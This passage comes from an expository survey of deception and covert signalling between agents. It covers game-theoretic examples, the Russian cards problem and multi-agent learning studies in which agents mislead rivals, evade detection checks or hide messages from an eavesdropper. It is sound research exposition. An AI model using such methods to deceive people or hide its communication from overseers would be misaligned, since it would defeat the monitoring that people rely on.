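A two-round version of the radio example shows why this can be worthwhile. The driver wins 1 point for choosing the right road in round 1 and 10 points in round 2. An enemy scout wins the same amounts when the driver chooses the wrong road. The depot moves at random between rounds, and the driver learns after round 1 whether the scout's report was true. For now, he has no sensor. If he catches the scout lying, her second report is worthless, so he guesses.

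| Enemy's plan | Round 1 | Round 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie at once | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Tell the truth, then lie | 0 | 10 | 10 |

An enemy therefore tells the truth in round 1, just as a friend would. A true first report is no evidence either way, so the driver should keep the chance that the speaker is an enemy at 25%. A driver who assumed that enemies always lie would lower it to zero.

If the driver had his sensor back for round 2, that mistake would lead him to follow the scout even when the sensor disagreed, because he would be certain she was a friend. He would be right 75% of the time, whereas a driver who still suspected her would follow the sensor and be right 85% of the time. With 10 at stake, the mistake would lose him 1 on average.

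Even so, a driver without a sensor should keep listening. If he believes both reports, he wins 1 in round 1 and an average of 7.5 in round 2, for a total of 8.5. If he ignores both and guesses, he averages 5.5.

The driver should believe the first report even if he thinks the scout is probably an enemy. Suppose q, the chance that she is an enemy, is 60%. There is an equilibrium in which an enemy tells the truth in round 1 two-thirds of the time, so the first report is true with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × ⅔ = 0.8. A true report lowers the chance that she is an enemy to 50%. In round 2, an enemy lies and the driver follows the report 60% of the time. The enemy then expects 10 × 0.6 = 6 from waiting, the same as from lying at once, so she has no reason to change her plan. In a single round with q at 60%, the driver would have learned nothing, but here the prospect of a bigger prize in round 2 makes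 the enemy more truthful in round 1, when the stakes are small.

An enemy scout gains by delaying her lie only if the second stake is more than twice the first. With stakes of 1 and 1, she gets 1.5 by lying at once and 1 by waiting, so she lies at once and the driver's simple rule is correct. In a longer series, if the driver begins by trusting the scout, an enemy still gains nothing by waiting as long as no stake is more than double the one before. A listener who can choose what to rely on a stranger for should therefore raise the stakes gradually, though this protects him only if he learns after each round whether she told the truth.

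Lies also come in degrees, and a small lie may be harder to catch than a claim that is the opposite of the truth. Trpin, Dobrosovestnova and Götzendorfer (2020), in *Lying, more or less*, simulated speakers who assert things they only partly believe to be false. They examined how the damage to the listener's beliefs depends on how severe the lies are and how much the listener trusts the liar.

### When the speaker reasons more deeply than the listener

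To solve the two-round game, the driver has to work out what an enemy would plan. The sceptical sellers that Schulz and colleagues simulated could do this because they modelled the buyer's reasoning. But an agent with nested models considers only opponents that reason less deeply than it does, so Bayesian updating can never lead it to the plan of an opponent that reasons more deeply.

In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) designed a defence for an agent whose opponent may be deceiving it. The agent compares the opponent's behaviour with what every opponent it can model would do. If the behaviour is not typical of any of them, the agent concludes that its opponent is outside its models and switches to a policy intended to keep the opponent from gaining by deception. The agent can do this without understanding the deception. In both test games, the opponent misleads through offers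 and moves, not verbal messages.

#### The ultimatum game

Two agents play twelve rounds. In each, a sender receives 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they divide the money that way. If it refuses, both get nothing.

The receiver can model a sender that makes random offers and two self-interested senders, one that insists on keeping at least 0.1 and one that insists on keeping at least 0.5. The receiver benefits from refusing a self-interested sender's low offers because the sender then offers more. It accepts any offer from a random sender, since refusing would gain it nothing.

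A self-interested sender that reasons one level deeper than the receiver can deceive it by opening with a generous offer that the self-interested senders in the receiver's model would be very unlikely to make. The receiver concludes that the offers are random, and the sender then cuts them sharply. The low offers don't count against that conclusion, because a random sender is as likely to make five offers of 0.1 in a row as any other particular sequence of five. In the simulations, the deceivers kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected.

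Five identical offers are possible from a random sender, but they are not typical of one. Alon and colleagues built two checks on this idea:

1. The receiver simulates 200 sequences of offers for each kind of sender and compresses each one with gzip, a common file-compression program. It compresses the real sequence too. Repetitive offers compress unusually well, which gives the deceiver away.
2. The receiver simulates how much it should have earned so far from each kind of sender, and compares this with what it has actually earned.

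Two settings, δ for the compression check and ω for the earnings check, determine how strict the receiver is. At 0.1, the real result must fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the simulated ones, and at 0.3 the range narrows to between the 30th and 70th. Once a kind of sender fails either check, the receiver rules it out for good. If the receiver rules out every kind, it refuses all further offers.

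Refusing everything also hurts the receiver. It works as a threat because a sender that reasons more steps ahead than the receiver can simulate it and foresee the refusals, so the sender has a reason to avoid them. Alon and colleagues even assume that the deceiver knows exactly how the receiver's checks work.

With δ at 0.1 and ω at 0.3, the defence reduced the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%. The deceivers still posed as random senders, but they had to vary their offers and give more away.

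The receiver's earnings improved less reliably. Without the defence, it earned about 0.1 per round. Against the deceiver that insisted on keeping only 0.1, the best settings doubled its earnings. Against the one that insisted on 0.5, most settings soon led to total refusal, and the receiver earned less than 0.1. It earned more than it did without the defence only when both settings were 0.1. So part of the gain in equality came from both agents earning less.

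#### False alarms

A sender that really is random can also fail the checks. The receiver should earn 0.5 per round from such a sender, but it earned only about 0.4 even at loose settings. At the strictest settings, the receiver almost always ended up wrongly refusing the sender.

The percentiles largely explain this. At a setting of 0.1, a single check rejects roughly one genuine sequence in five, and at 0.3 it rejects three in five. The receiver applies two such checks in every round and never reconsiders a rejection.

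Whether the defence is worthwhile therefore depends on how common deceivers are. Suppose the receiver loses 0.1 per round by using it against a genuine random sender and gains 0.1 per round against a deceiver, which roughly matches the better results in the simulations. The defence then benefits the receiver on average only if more than half of the senders that appear random are deceivers. Alon and colleagues describe the mechanism as overly aggressive and found no combination of settings that was best against every kind of sender.

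#### The zero-sum game

In the second game, one of two payoff tables applies for all twelve rounds. One agent chooses a row and the other a column. The row player may know which table applies, but the column player doesn't. The column player loses whatever the row player gains, and neither sees any payoffs until the end.

| Row player's gain | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
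| Table 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Table 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A simple row player that knows table 1 applies chooses the top row, because its payoffs average 2 across the three columns and the bottom row's average ⅔. In table 2 the bottom row has the higher average, so the player chooses that row. A column player that models such an opponent can infer from its moves which table applies, then pick the column where it loses nothing.

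A row player that reasons one level deeper starts with the bottom row in table 1. The column player infers that table 2 applies, picks the left column and loses 4. But a column player that reasons even more deeply recognizes the trick and picks the right column, so the row player loses 2 each time it plays the bottom row. The row player has no model of such an opponent and dismisses the losing moves as random noise.

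Alon and colleagues gave the checks to this row player, a deceiver whose opponent had outwitted it. With the payoffs hidden, the row player could only check for typical behaviour, by comparing how often the column player chose each column with how often a modelled opponent would. Once the check failed, the row player switched to the row with the better worst case. In table 1 that is the top row, where it gets at least 0. The column player's best reply is the middle column, which gives both agents 0.

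The defence sacrifices little in this game because the safe row is also the one an honest row player would choose. In the ultimatum game, the receiver can punish the sender only by giving up its own income.

#### Opponents that pass the checks

The checks limit a deceiver but don't force it to be honest. The deceiver can simulate the checks and take as much as they allow. Alon and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it.

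The patient enemy on the radio would pass both kinds of check, because until the big lie her reports are typical of a friend and the driver has won exactly what he would have won with a friend. The checks could detect her only after he had lost the 10. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that the framework should also prepare agents for a last-minute betrayal. Their earnings check already reacts to unexpectedly high rewards, but a listener who is suspicious of generosity will also punish his best teammates.

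### The cost of distrust

The listener's simplest defence is to ignore everyone. This requires no model of the speaker, and an enemy cannot defeat it by reasoning more deeply. If the speaker is certainly an enemy in a zero-sum game, the listener loses nothing by ignoring them.

A listener loses more by ignoring speakers when more of them are friends. A driver without a sensor who ignores the radio finds the depot half the time. If he believes the scout, he finds it with probability 1 − q, so believing her raises his chance by 25 percentage points when q is 25% and by 40 points when q is 10%.

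A listener can be right to ignore a speaker who is probably a friend if acting on a false report is dangerous. Suppose that staying at base is worth 0 to the driver, finding the depot is worth 1, and taking the wrong road into an ambush is worth −4. If q is the probability that the report is false, following it is worth (1 − q) − 4q on average, which is positive only if q is below 20%. At 25%, he should stay at base, even though the report is probably true.

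If a listener permanently excludes every speaker who sets off an alarm, most of the people he excludes may be friends. Suppose that 10 speakers in 100 are enemies, and that the alarm goes off for all of them but also for 40% of the friends. The listener then excludes 36 friends along with the 10 enemies and loses everything those friends would have told him later. In a hidden-role game, the group may vote out a friend who sets off the alarm.

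People can distrust messages so much that they do worse than if they had ignored them. In Battaglini and Makarov's game of subversion, teammates followed 22% of messages when 80% were true. If they were equally likely to follow true and false messages, they chose correctly about 33% of the time (0.22 × 0.8 + 0.78 × 0.2), compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no alarm with a degree of confidence that the behaviour fits the model. They also note that when the agents can talk, a warning may be enough to change a deceiver's behaviour. Either approach would let a listener rely less on a suspect speaker without cutting the speaker off, and would give a friend who set off the alarm by accident a chance to regain the listener's trust.

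## Can teammates inform each other in public without informing the rival?

Teammates can inform each other on a shared channel without informing a rival, but only if they know something the rival doesn't. If the teammate and the rival start with the same knowledge and hear the same words, the rival can draw every conclusion the teammate can. The teammates' advantage may be a secret key they agreed on earlier, something each has observed privately, or an experience they share. For example, if a scout's teammate once lost his hat at the northern site, the scout can radio "The depot is where you lost your hat", and only the teammate will know where to drive.

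### A key made from one coin toss

Before the scout sets out, she and her teammate toss a coin and keep the result secret. She will name the right site if it landed heads and the wrong one if it landed tails. Her teammate knows the result, so he always finds the depot. The rival may know everything about the arrangement except the result. If the rival hears "north", the coin may have landed heads and the depot is in the north, or it may have landed tails and the depot is in the south. Each combination had a probability of ½ × ½ = ¼, so the rival still thinks the two sites are equally likely and has to guess.

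With her original payoffs, the scout averages 0.5. She would average the same with a private line, and 1 less with a public report that everyone ignores. She has no reason to break the agreement, because saying the other word would send her teammate to the wrong site and leave her with −1.5.

The same method works for longer messages. Suppose there are ten sites, numbered 0 to 9, and she and her teammate have secretly drawn the digit 5. To report site 7, she adds 5 and drops the ten, which gives "2". Her teammate subtracts 5 to recover the site. To the rival, "2" could stand for any of the ten sites. Cryptographers call this a one-time pad, because each key is safe for only one message. If she used the digit 5 again and reported "6" the next day, the rival could subtract one report from the other and learn that the new depot is four sites further along. If it had meanwhile found the first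 depot at site 7, it could work out the key and read the second report. According to the thesis *Crossing Hands in the Russian Cards Problem*, people usually prefer other methods because of the number of keys this one needs.

In a simpler code, the scout always names the wrong site. Her teammate still finds the depot, and a rival that takes her literally always misses it, so she gets 2 instead of 0.5. But a rival that knows the code always finds the depot, and she gets −1. If p is the chance that the rival takes her literally, the reversal code gives her 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 on average. This beats the coin toss only if p is above ½, and the code stops working once the rival has compared a few reports with the facts.

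### Is a coded message a lie?

Under the reversal code, the scout says "south" when the depot is in the north. Her statement is false in ordinary English but true in the code she shares with her teammate. Whether she is lying depends on which of these two agreed meanings counts.

The ordinary meaning of a speaker's words should probably count unless she has told all her listeners that she is using a code. By that rule, saying "south" under the secret reversal code is a lie, even though the teammate understands it correctly. If she has announced that a hidden coin decides whether her words are reversed, "south" is not a lie, because nobody who knows the arrangement will take it as a claim about the south.

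Whether she deceives the rival depends on why she chose the code. Once she and her teammate have agreed on reversal, she has to say "south" to inform him, whatever the rival does. But if the rival had been going to the wrong site anyway, she would have had no reason to choose reversal over plain English. She chose it to steer the rival, so she deceives the rival by the test of Ward and colleagues. With the coin toss, a rival that takes her literally is right half the time, as it would be by guessing, so on average she gains nothing from its mistakes.

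### Seven cards and no agreed secret

Teammates who have never agreed on a key can sometimes use what each has seen privately to inform each other in public without informing the rival. The standard example is the Russian cards problem. According to *Crossing Hands in the Russian Cards Problem*, Kirkman first posed it in 1847, and it became better known after a Russian mathematics olympiad used it in 2000.

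A dealer shuffles seven cards, numbered 0 to 6, and gives three to Alice, three to Bob and one to Eve, the eavesdropper. Alice holds 0, 1 and 2, written 012. Bob holds 345 and Eve holds 6. Each player sees only their own cards. Alice and Bob want to learn each other's hands, but they can speak only in public and must tell the truth. Eve must not be able to work out who holds any card except her own.

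Most of the obvious statements fail. If Alice says "I have 0 or 3" and Eve holds the 3, Eve learns that Alice has the 0. Alice can't rule this out, because she doesn't know which card Eve has. "I have 0 or 1" also fails, even though Alice holds both cards and Eve can't eliminate either. In *The case of the hidden hand*, van Ditmarsch (2004) points out that Eve can reason that a cautious Alice would have kept quiet if she had held only one of them, because Eve might have held the other. Eve therefore concludes that Alice holds both.

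*Keeping secrets with public communication* (van Ditmarsch, 2002) describes a subtler failure. Alice says, "Either I have 012, or I have none of those cards." Bob knows that she has 012, because he holds three of the other four cards. Eve, who holds 6, can narrow Alice's hand to 012 or 345. With 345, though, Alice would have risked revealing some of Bob's cards, because Eve might have held 0 and would then have learned that Bob had 1 and 2. A careful Alice would make the statement only with 012, so Eve learns all three of her cards.

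Van Ditmarsch therefore sets a stricter requirement. After each announcement, it must be common knowledge that Eve cannot tell who holds any card but her own, meaning that everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

### An announcement that works

Alice says, "My hand is one of 012, 034, 056, 135 and 246."

Bob holds 3, 4 and 5, so he can cross out every hand that contains one of them. That eliminates 034, 056, 135 and 246, and leaves 012. He would have succeeded with any other cards too. Any two hands on the list share at most one card, so together they use at least five of the seven cards and leave at most two for Bob. Since he has three, at most one hand on the list can be compatible with his.

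Eve can rule out only the hands that contain her single card. The table lists the hands that would remain for each card she might hold.

| Eve's card | Hands that Alice may still have |
|---|---|
| 0 | 135, 246 |
| 1 | 034, 056, 246 |
| 2 | 034, 056, 135 |
| 3 | 012, 056, 246 |
| 4 | 012, 056, 135 |
| 5 | 012, 034, 246 |
| 6 | 012, 034, 135 |

In the actual deal Eve holds 6, so she is left with 012, 034 and 135 as Alice's possible hands. Each of the other six cards is in at least one of these hands and missing from at least one, so Eve can't tell whether Alice or Bob holds it. The other rows have the same property, so Alice knows that her announcement is safe without knowing Eve's card, and Eve learns nothing from Alice's decision to make it.

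Bob then says, "Eve has the 6." Alice can now work out that he holds the remaining cards, 3, 4 and 5. Eve learns nothing new, because she can see her own card.

Alice has to choose the list carefully. If she leaves out 246, an Eve who held the 0 could rule out every hand but 135 and would know Alice's whole hand. The real Eve, who holds the 6, can reason that Alice would have avoided that risk unless she held the 0 herself. Similar reasoning tells Eve that Alice holds the 1, and the only listed hand with both cards is 012.

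Adding a hand can be just as harmful, although it makes the statement vaguer. Suppose Alice adds 245, and everyone knows that the exchange should end after one statement from each player. If Alice had 245 or 246, Bob might have 013 and be unable to tell which of the two she had. Eve concludes that Alice has neither, since Alice was sure that Bob would understand. That leaves the same four hands as before, which give Alice away.

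### What the eavesdropper still learns

Eve can't place any card for certain, but the announcement may still improve her odds. Those odds are easy to calculate for another of van Ditmarsch's solutions. Alice adds up her cards, divides by 7 and announces the remainder, which is 3. Bob's cards add up to 12, and all seven cards add up to 21, which is a multiple of 7. Eve's card must therefore bring 3 + 12 up to a multiple of 7, so Bob knows that she has the 6 and Alice has the rest.

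Five hands leave a remainder of 3: 012, 046, 136, 145 and 235. Eve crosses out the two that contain her 6, leaving 012, 145 and 235, which are equally likely. Two of these contain the 1, so she now gives Alice a 2/3 chance of holding it, up from ½ before the announcement. If Eve could bet on who held the 1, the announcement would help her.

Swanson and Stinson (2012), in *Combinatorial Solutions Providing Improved Security for the Generalized Russian Cards Problem*, distinguish two levels of protection. Security is weak if Eve can't be certain who holds any card, and perfect if every card that she doesn't hold is exactly as likely to be with Alice as it was before. Alice can achieve perfect security with a list of seven hands in which every pair of cards appears exactly once, such as

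012, 034, 056, 135, 146, 236, 245.

Eve crosses out the three hands that contain the 6 and is left with 012, 034, 135 and 245. Each of the other six cards appears in exactly two of these four hands, so the chance that Alice holds it is still ½. Bob can still identify Alice's hand, because again no two hands share more than one card.

Alice must also pick at random, with equal chances, among the several lists of this kind that contain her hand. If she preferred certain lists when she held certain cards, Eve could judge some hands more likely than others. Swanson and Stinson assume that Eve knows the whole method, since secret methods tend to leak. They describe a set of ten seven-hand lists in which every possible hand appears exactly twice, so Alice only has to toss a fair coin to choose between the two lists that contain hers.

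The exchange also gives Alice and Bob a secret key. They know which of the four hands is real, but to Eve all four are equally likely. They can number the hands 0 to 3 in the order they appear on the list and use the real hand's number as a two-bit key, which is enough to hide two reports about the depot from Eve.

### When the rival knows too much

The method depends on Eve having much less private information than Alice. Swanson and Stinson prove that Alice must hold at least two more cards than Eve for a single announcement to tell Bob her hand without letting Eve work out who has any card Eve doesn't hold. Alice has three cards and Eve has one, so Alice just meets this condition. If Eve held two cards instead, every announcement that told Bob Alice's hand would risk revealing to Eve who holds some card.

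Perfect security is harder still. Suppose Alice has four cards, Bob seven and Eve two. Before any announcement, each card that Eve doesn't hold has a 4/11 probability of being Alice's, and perfect security would keep it there. One known method lets Bob learn Alice's hand, but it raises the probability to 1/2 for two particular cards and lowers it to 1/3 for the other nine. Swanson and Stinson show that when Alice holds exactly two more cards than Eve, a method that treats all the permitted announcements evenly can be perfectly secure only if Eve has a single card.

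These limits apply when Alice makes only one announcement. *A colouring protocol for the generalized Russian cards problem* (2012) presented what appears to be the first method that works for some deals in which the eavesdropper has more cards than Alice. *A geometric protocol for cryptography with cards* (2013) solved many more cases, but it was still unknown exactly which deals have a solution.

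Where a solution exists, Eve can't work out Alice's hand however much she calculates, because the facts she has are compatible with several hands. Van Ditmarsch contrasts this with public-key cryptography, the usual protection for messages on the internet, where an eavesdropper could in principle recover the secret but the calculation is too difficult.

Alice and Bob can each learn something about the other's hand from their own cards, because no card can be in both hands. A scout and a teammate can do the same only if what each has seen is related to what the other knows. If both have watched the same road, for example, they may have noticed the same truck and can use its colour instead of the coin.

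### A game that bans secret codes

In contract bridge, two competing partnerships share a channel, and each of the four players sees only their own thirteen cards during the bidding. Players bid in turn for the right to name the trump suit, and they use each bid to tell their partner something about their hand, but the opponents hear every bid too.

Bridge partners could agree in private that a bid of hearts means long spades, but the rules require each partnership to disclose its agreements to the opponents. A player may still make a misleading bid, as long as it surprises the partner as much as the opponents. But a partner who believes the bid may raise it and commit the partnership to a contract it can't make. The partner's presence therefore discourages lying, as a teammate's does in Farrell and Gibbons's case of one-sided discipline. If a player bluffs so often that the partner learns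 to allow for it, the bluff becomes an agreement that they must disclose.

Disclosing the method doesn't make partner and opponent equally informed, because the partner interprets each bid using thirteen cards that the opponents can't see. For instance, a partner who holds most of the spades has good reason to doubt a bid that promises many spades.

The mathematician Peter Winkler saw that partners could use such cards as a key. In a made-up example of his idea, West's bids have shown that he holds two of the three top hearts (ace, king and queen), and East's reply has shown that East holds the third. The partners know which heart East has, while the opponents know only that it is one of the three. The key is 0 if East has the queen, 1 if East has the king and 2 if East has the ace. West wants to recommend one of the three other suits, numbered 0 to 2. He adds the key to the suit's number,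 subtracts 3 if the total is 3 or more, and signals the result. If East has the ace and West wants suit 1, West signals 1 + 2 − 3 = 0.

The partners can explain all of this to their opponents without revealing the suit, as long as East's heart is equally likely to be any of the three. The opponents can read the signal only after the top hearts have been played, which may be too late. Requiring players to disclose their methods is therefore not enough to keep both sides equally informed, and tournament organizers have commonly banned encrypted signals as well.

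### Networks that learned to keep a secret

People invented Alice's lists and the scout's code. In *Learning to protect communications with adversarial neural cryptography* (2016), Martín Abadi and David Andersen tested whether neural networks, programs that learn from examples or rewards, could discover a code of their own. One network sent a message to a second that shared its key, while a third tried to read the message without the key.

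Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, turned the idea into a small test for learning agents called covert communication. Alice receives one of two possible messages and a random key that changes every round. She sends a signal that both Bob and Eve observe. Bob also has the key, but Eve doesn't. Both try to reconstruct the message, and Alice and Bob gain when Bob succeeds and lose when Eve does. Lowe and colleagues left out several techniques from the earlier experiment, such as training the two sides in turns and adjusting Eve's objective.

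They compared two ways of training. In separate training, each agent learns only from its own observations and rewards. In joint training, the part of the program that evaluates an agent's choices also uses information about what the other agents observe and do, but the agent acts without this help after training. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Training of Alice and Bob | Training of Eve | Bob correct | Eve correct |
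|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | Joint | 96.5% | 52.1% |
| Joint | Separate | 96.8% | 44.4% |
| Separate | Joint | 65.3% | 64.3% |
| Separate | Separate | 92.7% | 67.6% |

When Alice and Bob trained jointly, Bob almost always recovered the message, and a jointly trained Eve did little better than guess. When Alice and Bob trained separately, Eve was correct about two thirds of the time. With separate training, Bob's key gave him an advantage of only one percentage point over a jointly trained Eve.

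Eve's 44.4% accuracy is evidence against secrecy, although it may look like the best result for Alice and Bob. If the two messages are equally common and Alice's signal reveals nothing to someone without the key, Eve will be right 50% of the time whatever she does. If she is reliably right less often than that, she is responding to something in the signal but misreading it. Reversing her answers would have made her right 55.6% of the time.

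Ahilan and Dayan (2020), in *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication*, showed how a speaker and its ally, Bob, can do better than they would by only keeping their messages secret from a rival, Eve. The agents learn partly from stored records of past rounds, in which the speaker was still using an older code. Ahilan and Dayan replaced each old message with the one the speaker would send now, so that Bob could practise on the current code. The two allies would score 1 if Bob was always right and Eve always wrong, and an average of 0.5 if Bob was always right and Eve guessed, so they could average more than 0.5 only if Eve did worse than guessing.

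With this correction, the allies scored above 0.5 against an Eve who trained without it. They had learned to ignore the key and instead exploit regularities in Eve's behaviour, sending signals that Bob read correctly and Eve misread. For example, if Eve has learned that a certain signal stands for message 1, Alice and Bob can switch its meaning to message 2, and Eve will be wrong until she catches up. The allies could do this even when Ahilan and Dayan took the key away, because they knew the latest version of their code and Eve didn't.

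That advantage lasts only as long as the allies adapt faster than Eve. When Ahilan and Dayan gave the correction to Eve instead, the allies' score fell. An Eve with an up-to-date copy of Bob's network would read any message that doesn't depend on the key as well as Bob does. The allies had become good at misleading one particular opponent, and no one could tell from their high score that they had stopped using the key.

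Success early in training can be equally misleading. Ryu, Shin and Park (2021), in *Cooperative and Competitive Biases for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained allies by five methods against an Eve who kept learning. Allies trained by two of the methods did well at first, then lost reward as Eve improved. In Ryu and colleagues' own method, each agent learns as if its allies were more helpful and its enemies more hostile than they are. Allies trained this way kept their high reward until the end of training. But Ryu and colleagues tested each method in only four runs. Eve also always learned by Lowe and colleagues' older method, so a better-trained Eve might have caught up with those allies too.

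Fooling a trained Eve therefore doesn't prove that a code is secret. A code is perfectly secret, in Swanson and Stinson's sense, if the signal leaves the odds unchanged for every possible eavesdropper, including one who knows the method. An experiment tests only the eavesdropper that took part, with its particular network and amount of training. A stricter experiment would freeze Alice and Bob after training and then train several new Eves against them. If any new Eve did better than chance, the code would be leaking, but even if none did, a more capable Eve might still succeed.

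With only two messages, an experimenter can check the code more directly by feeding Alice each message with many random keys and counting how often she sends each signal. If the frequencies are the same for both messages, no Eve can do better than guessing from a single signal. This result applies only when the key is fresh in every round, because an Eve who heard several messages under the same key might still find a pattern.

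## What do learning agents do when rivals can overhear them?

When a rival can overhear them, agents that learn their own signals without a secret key may keep informing their teammates, share less information, or mislead. Their behavior depends on whose success they are rewarded for, whether they can learn how much their messages hurt them, and whether their listeners also keep learning.

### How a signal gets its meaning

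In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that led to high rewards. Suppose a scout can flash a red or a green lamp at a driver who is looking for a depot, and both start by acting at random. In one round, the depot is in the north, the scout flashes red, and the driver happens to go north. Both get a reward, so the scout becomes slightly more likely to flash red when the depot is in the north, and the driver becomes slightly more likely to go north after seeing red. After enough rounds, red means "north", though green would have worked just as well.

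*Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* points out that a signal and the response to it may each be useless or harmful without the other, so an automatic design process can easily discard one before the other appears.

Some training methods let the listener correct the speaker. If messages are numbers, the listener's network can calculate how a slightly higher or lower number would have changed its results and pass that correction back to the speaker's network. After training, the agents send only the messages over the channel.

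Experimenters can say that agents communicate only if the speaker's messages vary with what it knows or plans and the listener acts differently because of them. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, describe agents whose messages revealed what they would do next but had no effect on other agents. Experimenters can check the speaker by counting how often each message occurs in each situation, and the listener by swapping the messages or switching off the channel.

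### Predators whose prey can listen

*Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Communication Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vanneste, Van Wijnsberghe and colleagues, 2021) measured what a team loses when its rivals hear all its messages. Two predators chase two prey for 30 steps. Each predator has to get close to one particular prey, but only its partner knows which one. The predators can send each other a single number, and the prey can't send anything. Each prey tries to stay as far as possible from the predator assigned to it, but can't tell which predator that is without listening in.

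Vanneste and colleagues trained both sides five times under each of four conditions. The table gives the predators' rewards, and numbers closer to zero are better. The last column shows the highest reward in each training run, averaged over the five runs.

| Condition | Average over training | Average peak |
|---|---|---|
| Each predator sees its own target | −50.9 | −18.6 |
| Private messages | −64.5 | −17.6 |
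| Messages that the prey overhear | −129.2 | −24.0 |
| No messages | −119.8 | −43.6 |

With private messages, the predators did almost as well as if they could see their own targets. Peak reward was 26 points higher with private messages than with silence, and the prey's overhearing reduced that gain by only 6.4 points. Averaged over training, private messages raised the predators' reward by 55 points and overhearing lowered it by 65, so overheard predators did slightly worse than predators that never communicated. That difference means little, because the standard deviations in those two conditions were 70 and 76.

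Vanneste and colleagues compared the predators' messages with their targets and found that the predators had developed a code in both the private and the public condition. Each message was a number, and the partner could tell from its sign which prey to chase. This ruled out the lack of a code as the reason the predators did badly in public. Vanneste and colleagues conclude that the predators lost reward because the prey could work out who was hunting them.

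The predators may have been honest more because of how they were trained than because honesty helped them. The speaker's network learned from corrections sent back by its partner's network, which showed how a different message would have helped the partner but did not directly show how the prey would respond. The speaker's network could also only convert its input into one number using a fixed linear formula, which limited how subtle its messages could be. Predators that could learn how much each message hurt them might have gone quiet or tried to mislead the prey. Vanneste and colleagues suggest letting agents encrypt their messages and reason about how opponents will react to them in future work.

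### A conflict of adjustable size

The predators and prey have directly opposed interests. In *Emergent Communication under Competition*, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2021) built a game with an adjustable level of conflict between one speaker and one listener. The speaker knows where a target lies on a circle and sends a message, and the listener then chooses a point. Their ideal points are a fixed angle apart. At 0° they want the same point, and at 180° they want opposite points.

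Suppose each player loses one point for every degree between the listener's choice and that player's ideal point. If the listener guesses, both lose 90 on average. If the listener learns the truth and chooses its own ideal point, it loses nothing and the speaker loses the angle between the two ideal points. Complete honesty therefore beats silence for the speaker only if that angle is below 90°. At 120°, both would still do better than under guessing if the listener chose the midpoint, where each would lose 60, but the speaker can't make it do that. At 180°, the two losses always add up to 180, so the game is zero-sum.

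Noukhovitch and colleagues tested seven levels of conflict. The agents communicated roughly in proportion to how much their interests aligned, and at conflict levels of about 120° and above, they did not communicate effectively. Ordinary learning algorithms were enough to produce this partial communication, although earlier work had reported only failures between competing agents.

Even a small conflict gives the speaker a reason to distort its reports. When the conflict is 30°, a speaker whom the listener believes can name a point 30° short of the truth, and the listener will choose the speaker's ideal point. Once the listener learns to add 30° to correct for this, the speaker does better by naming a point 60° short, and so on. In the laboratory games where speakers exaggerated a number, they eventually reached the highest number allowed. A circle has no highest point, so with these payoffs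 the distortion can keep growing. The agents probably understood each other at moderate levels of conflict because each adapted quickly enough to the other's changes, not because they had settled on a code.

Noukhovitch and colleagues also distinguish communication from manipulation, in which the speaker benefits from influencing the listener but the listener doesn't. When their ideal points are 120° apart, a speaker that draws the listener to the speaker's own ideal point leaves the listener 120° from where it wants to be, whereas guessing would leave it 90° away on average. An experimenter who checked only whether messages changed behaviour would count this as successful communication.

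The agents in the 2021 paper learned as if the other player were a fixed part of the environment. An opponent-aware learner also considers how its behaviour will change what the other player learns next. When both players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma learn this way, they start to reciprocate and cooperate. An opponent-aware speaker might likewise exaggerate less, because it would foresee the listener learning to discount its reports. The Prisoner's Dilemma is only indirect evidence for this, since its players send no messages. Noukhovitch and colleagues do not report whether opponent-aware agents could communicate beyond 120°.

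### Were earlier competitions real?

Noukhovitch and colleagues argue that earlier successes at communication under competition came from games that were not truly competitive. Their examples include IC3Net and the work of Liang and colleagues, and readers can check the argument by looking at the rewards in each.

IC3Net is a 2019 system by Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar in which each agent learns when to communicate and when to stay silent. In the "mixed" version of its predator game, a predator that reaches the prey earns the same reward no matter how many others arrive, so it loses no reward by telling them where the prey is. In the "competitive" version, the reward shrinks as more predators arrive, which gives a predator that has found the prey a reason to keep quiet.

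In *On Emergent Communication in Competitive Multi-Agent Teams* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2020), two teams play a guessing game side by side. In each team, one agent sees an object, and the other asks questions to find out two of its attributes, such as colour and shape. The agents invent the language they use. In the competitive version, a team's reward also depends on the other team's result.

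| Team's own result | Other team is right | Other team is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +R | +R |
| Wrong | −100R | −10R |

A team gains from its rival's failure only when it also answers wrongly, in which case it loses 90R less. The game is therefore far from zero-sum, but the teams do compete over rewards, mostly while they are still making mistakes. If a team is right 90% of the time, its rival's success lowers its average reward by 0.1 × 90R = 9R, which is more than it earns for a correct answer. At 99%, the reduction is only 0.9R.

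The criticism is stronger for the messages. The teams could overhear each other in some versions, but each was asking about its own object. Learning that the other team's object is blue doesn't help a team identify its own, so a speaker had little reason to hide anything. Liang and colleagues also replaced the overheard messages with zeros when they tested a team. They found that competition made teams more accurate and helped them develop informative languages faster. This could well be true, but it shows competition encouraging teams to practise. It doesn't show how a team would communicate if its rivals could use what they heard.

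### One selfish agent in a cooperative team

*The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) studies agents that move around a grid and share what they see with any agent in range, which combines it with other messages and passes it on. Blumenkamp and Prorok first trained a team in which every agent learned to raise the total reward, so the agents had good reason to trust each other's messages. They then replaced one member with an agent that learned to raise only its own reward, and kept the rest of the team unchanged while it learned.

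The experiments used three tasks. In the first two, six agents earn rewards for entering cells that no agent has visited, anywhere on the grid in one task and only in its right half in the other. In the third, sixteen agents must each reach a goal and stay there, and no two agents can occupy the same cell. The table gives a team member's average reward, then the selfish agent's.

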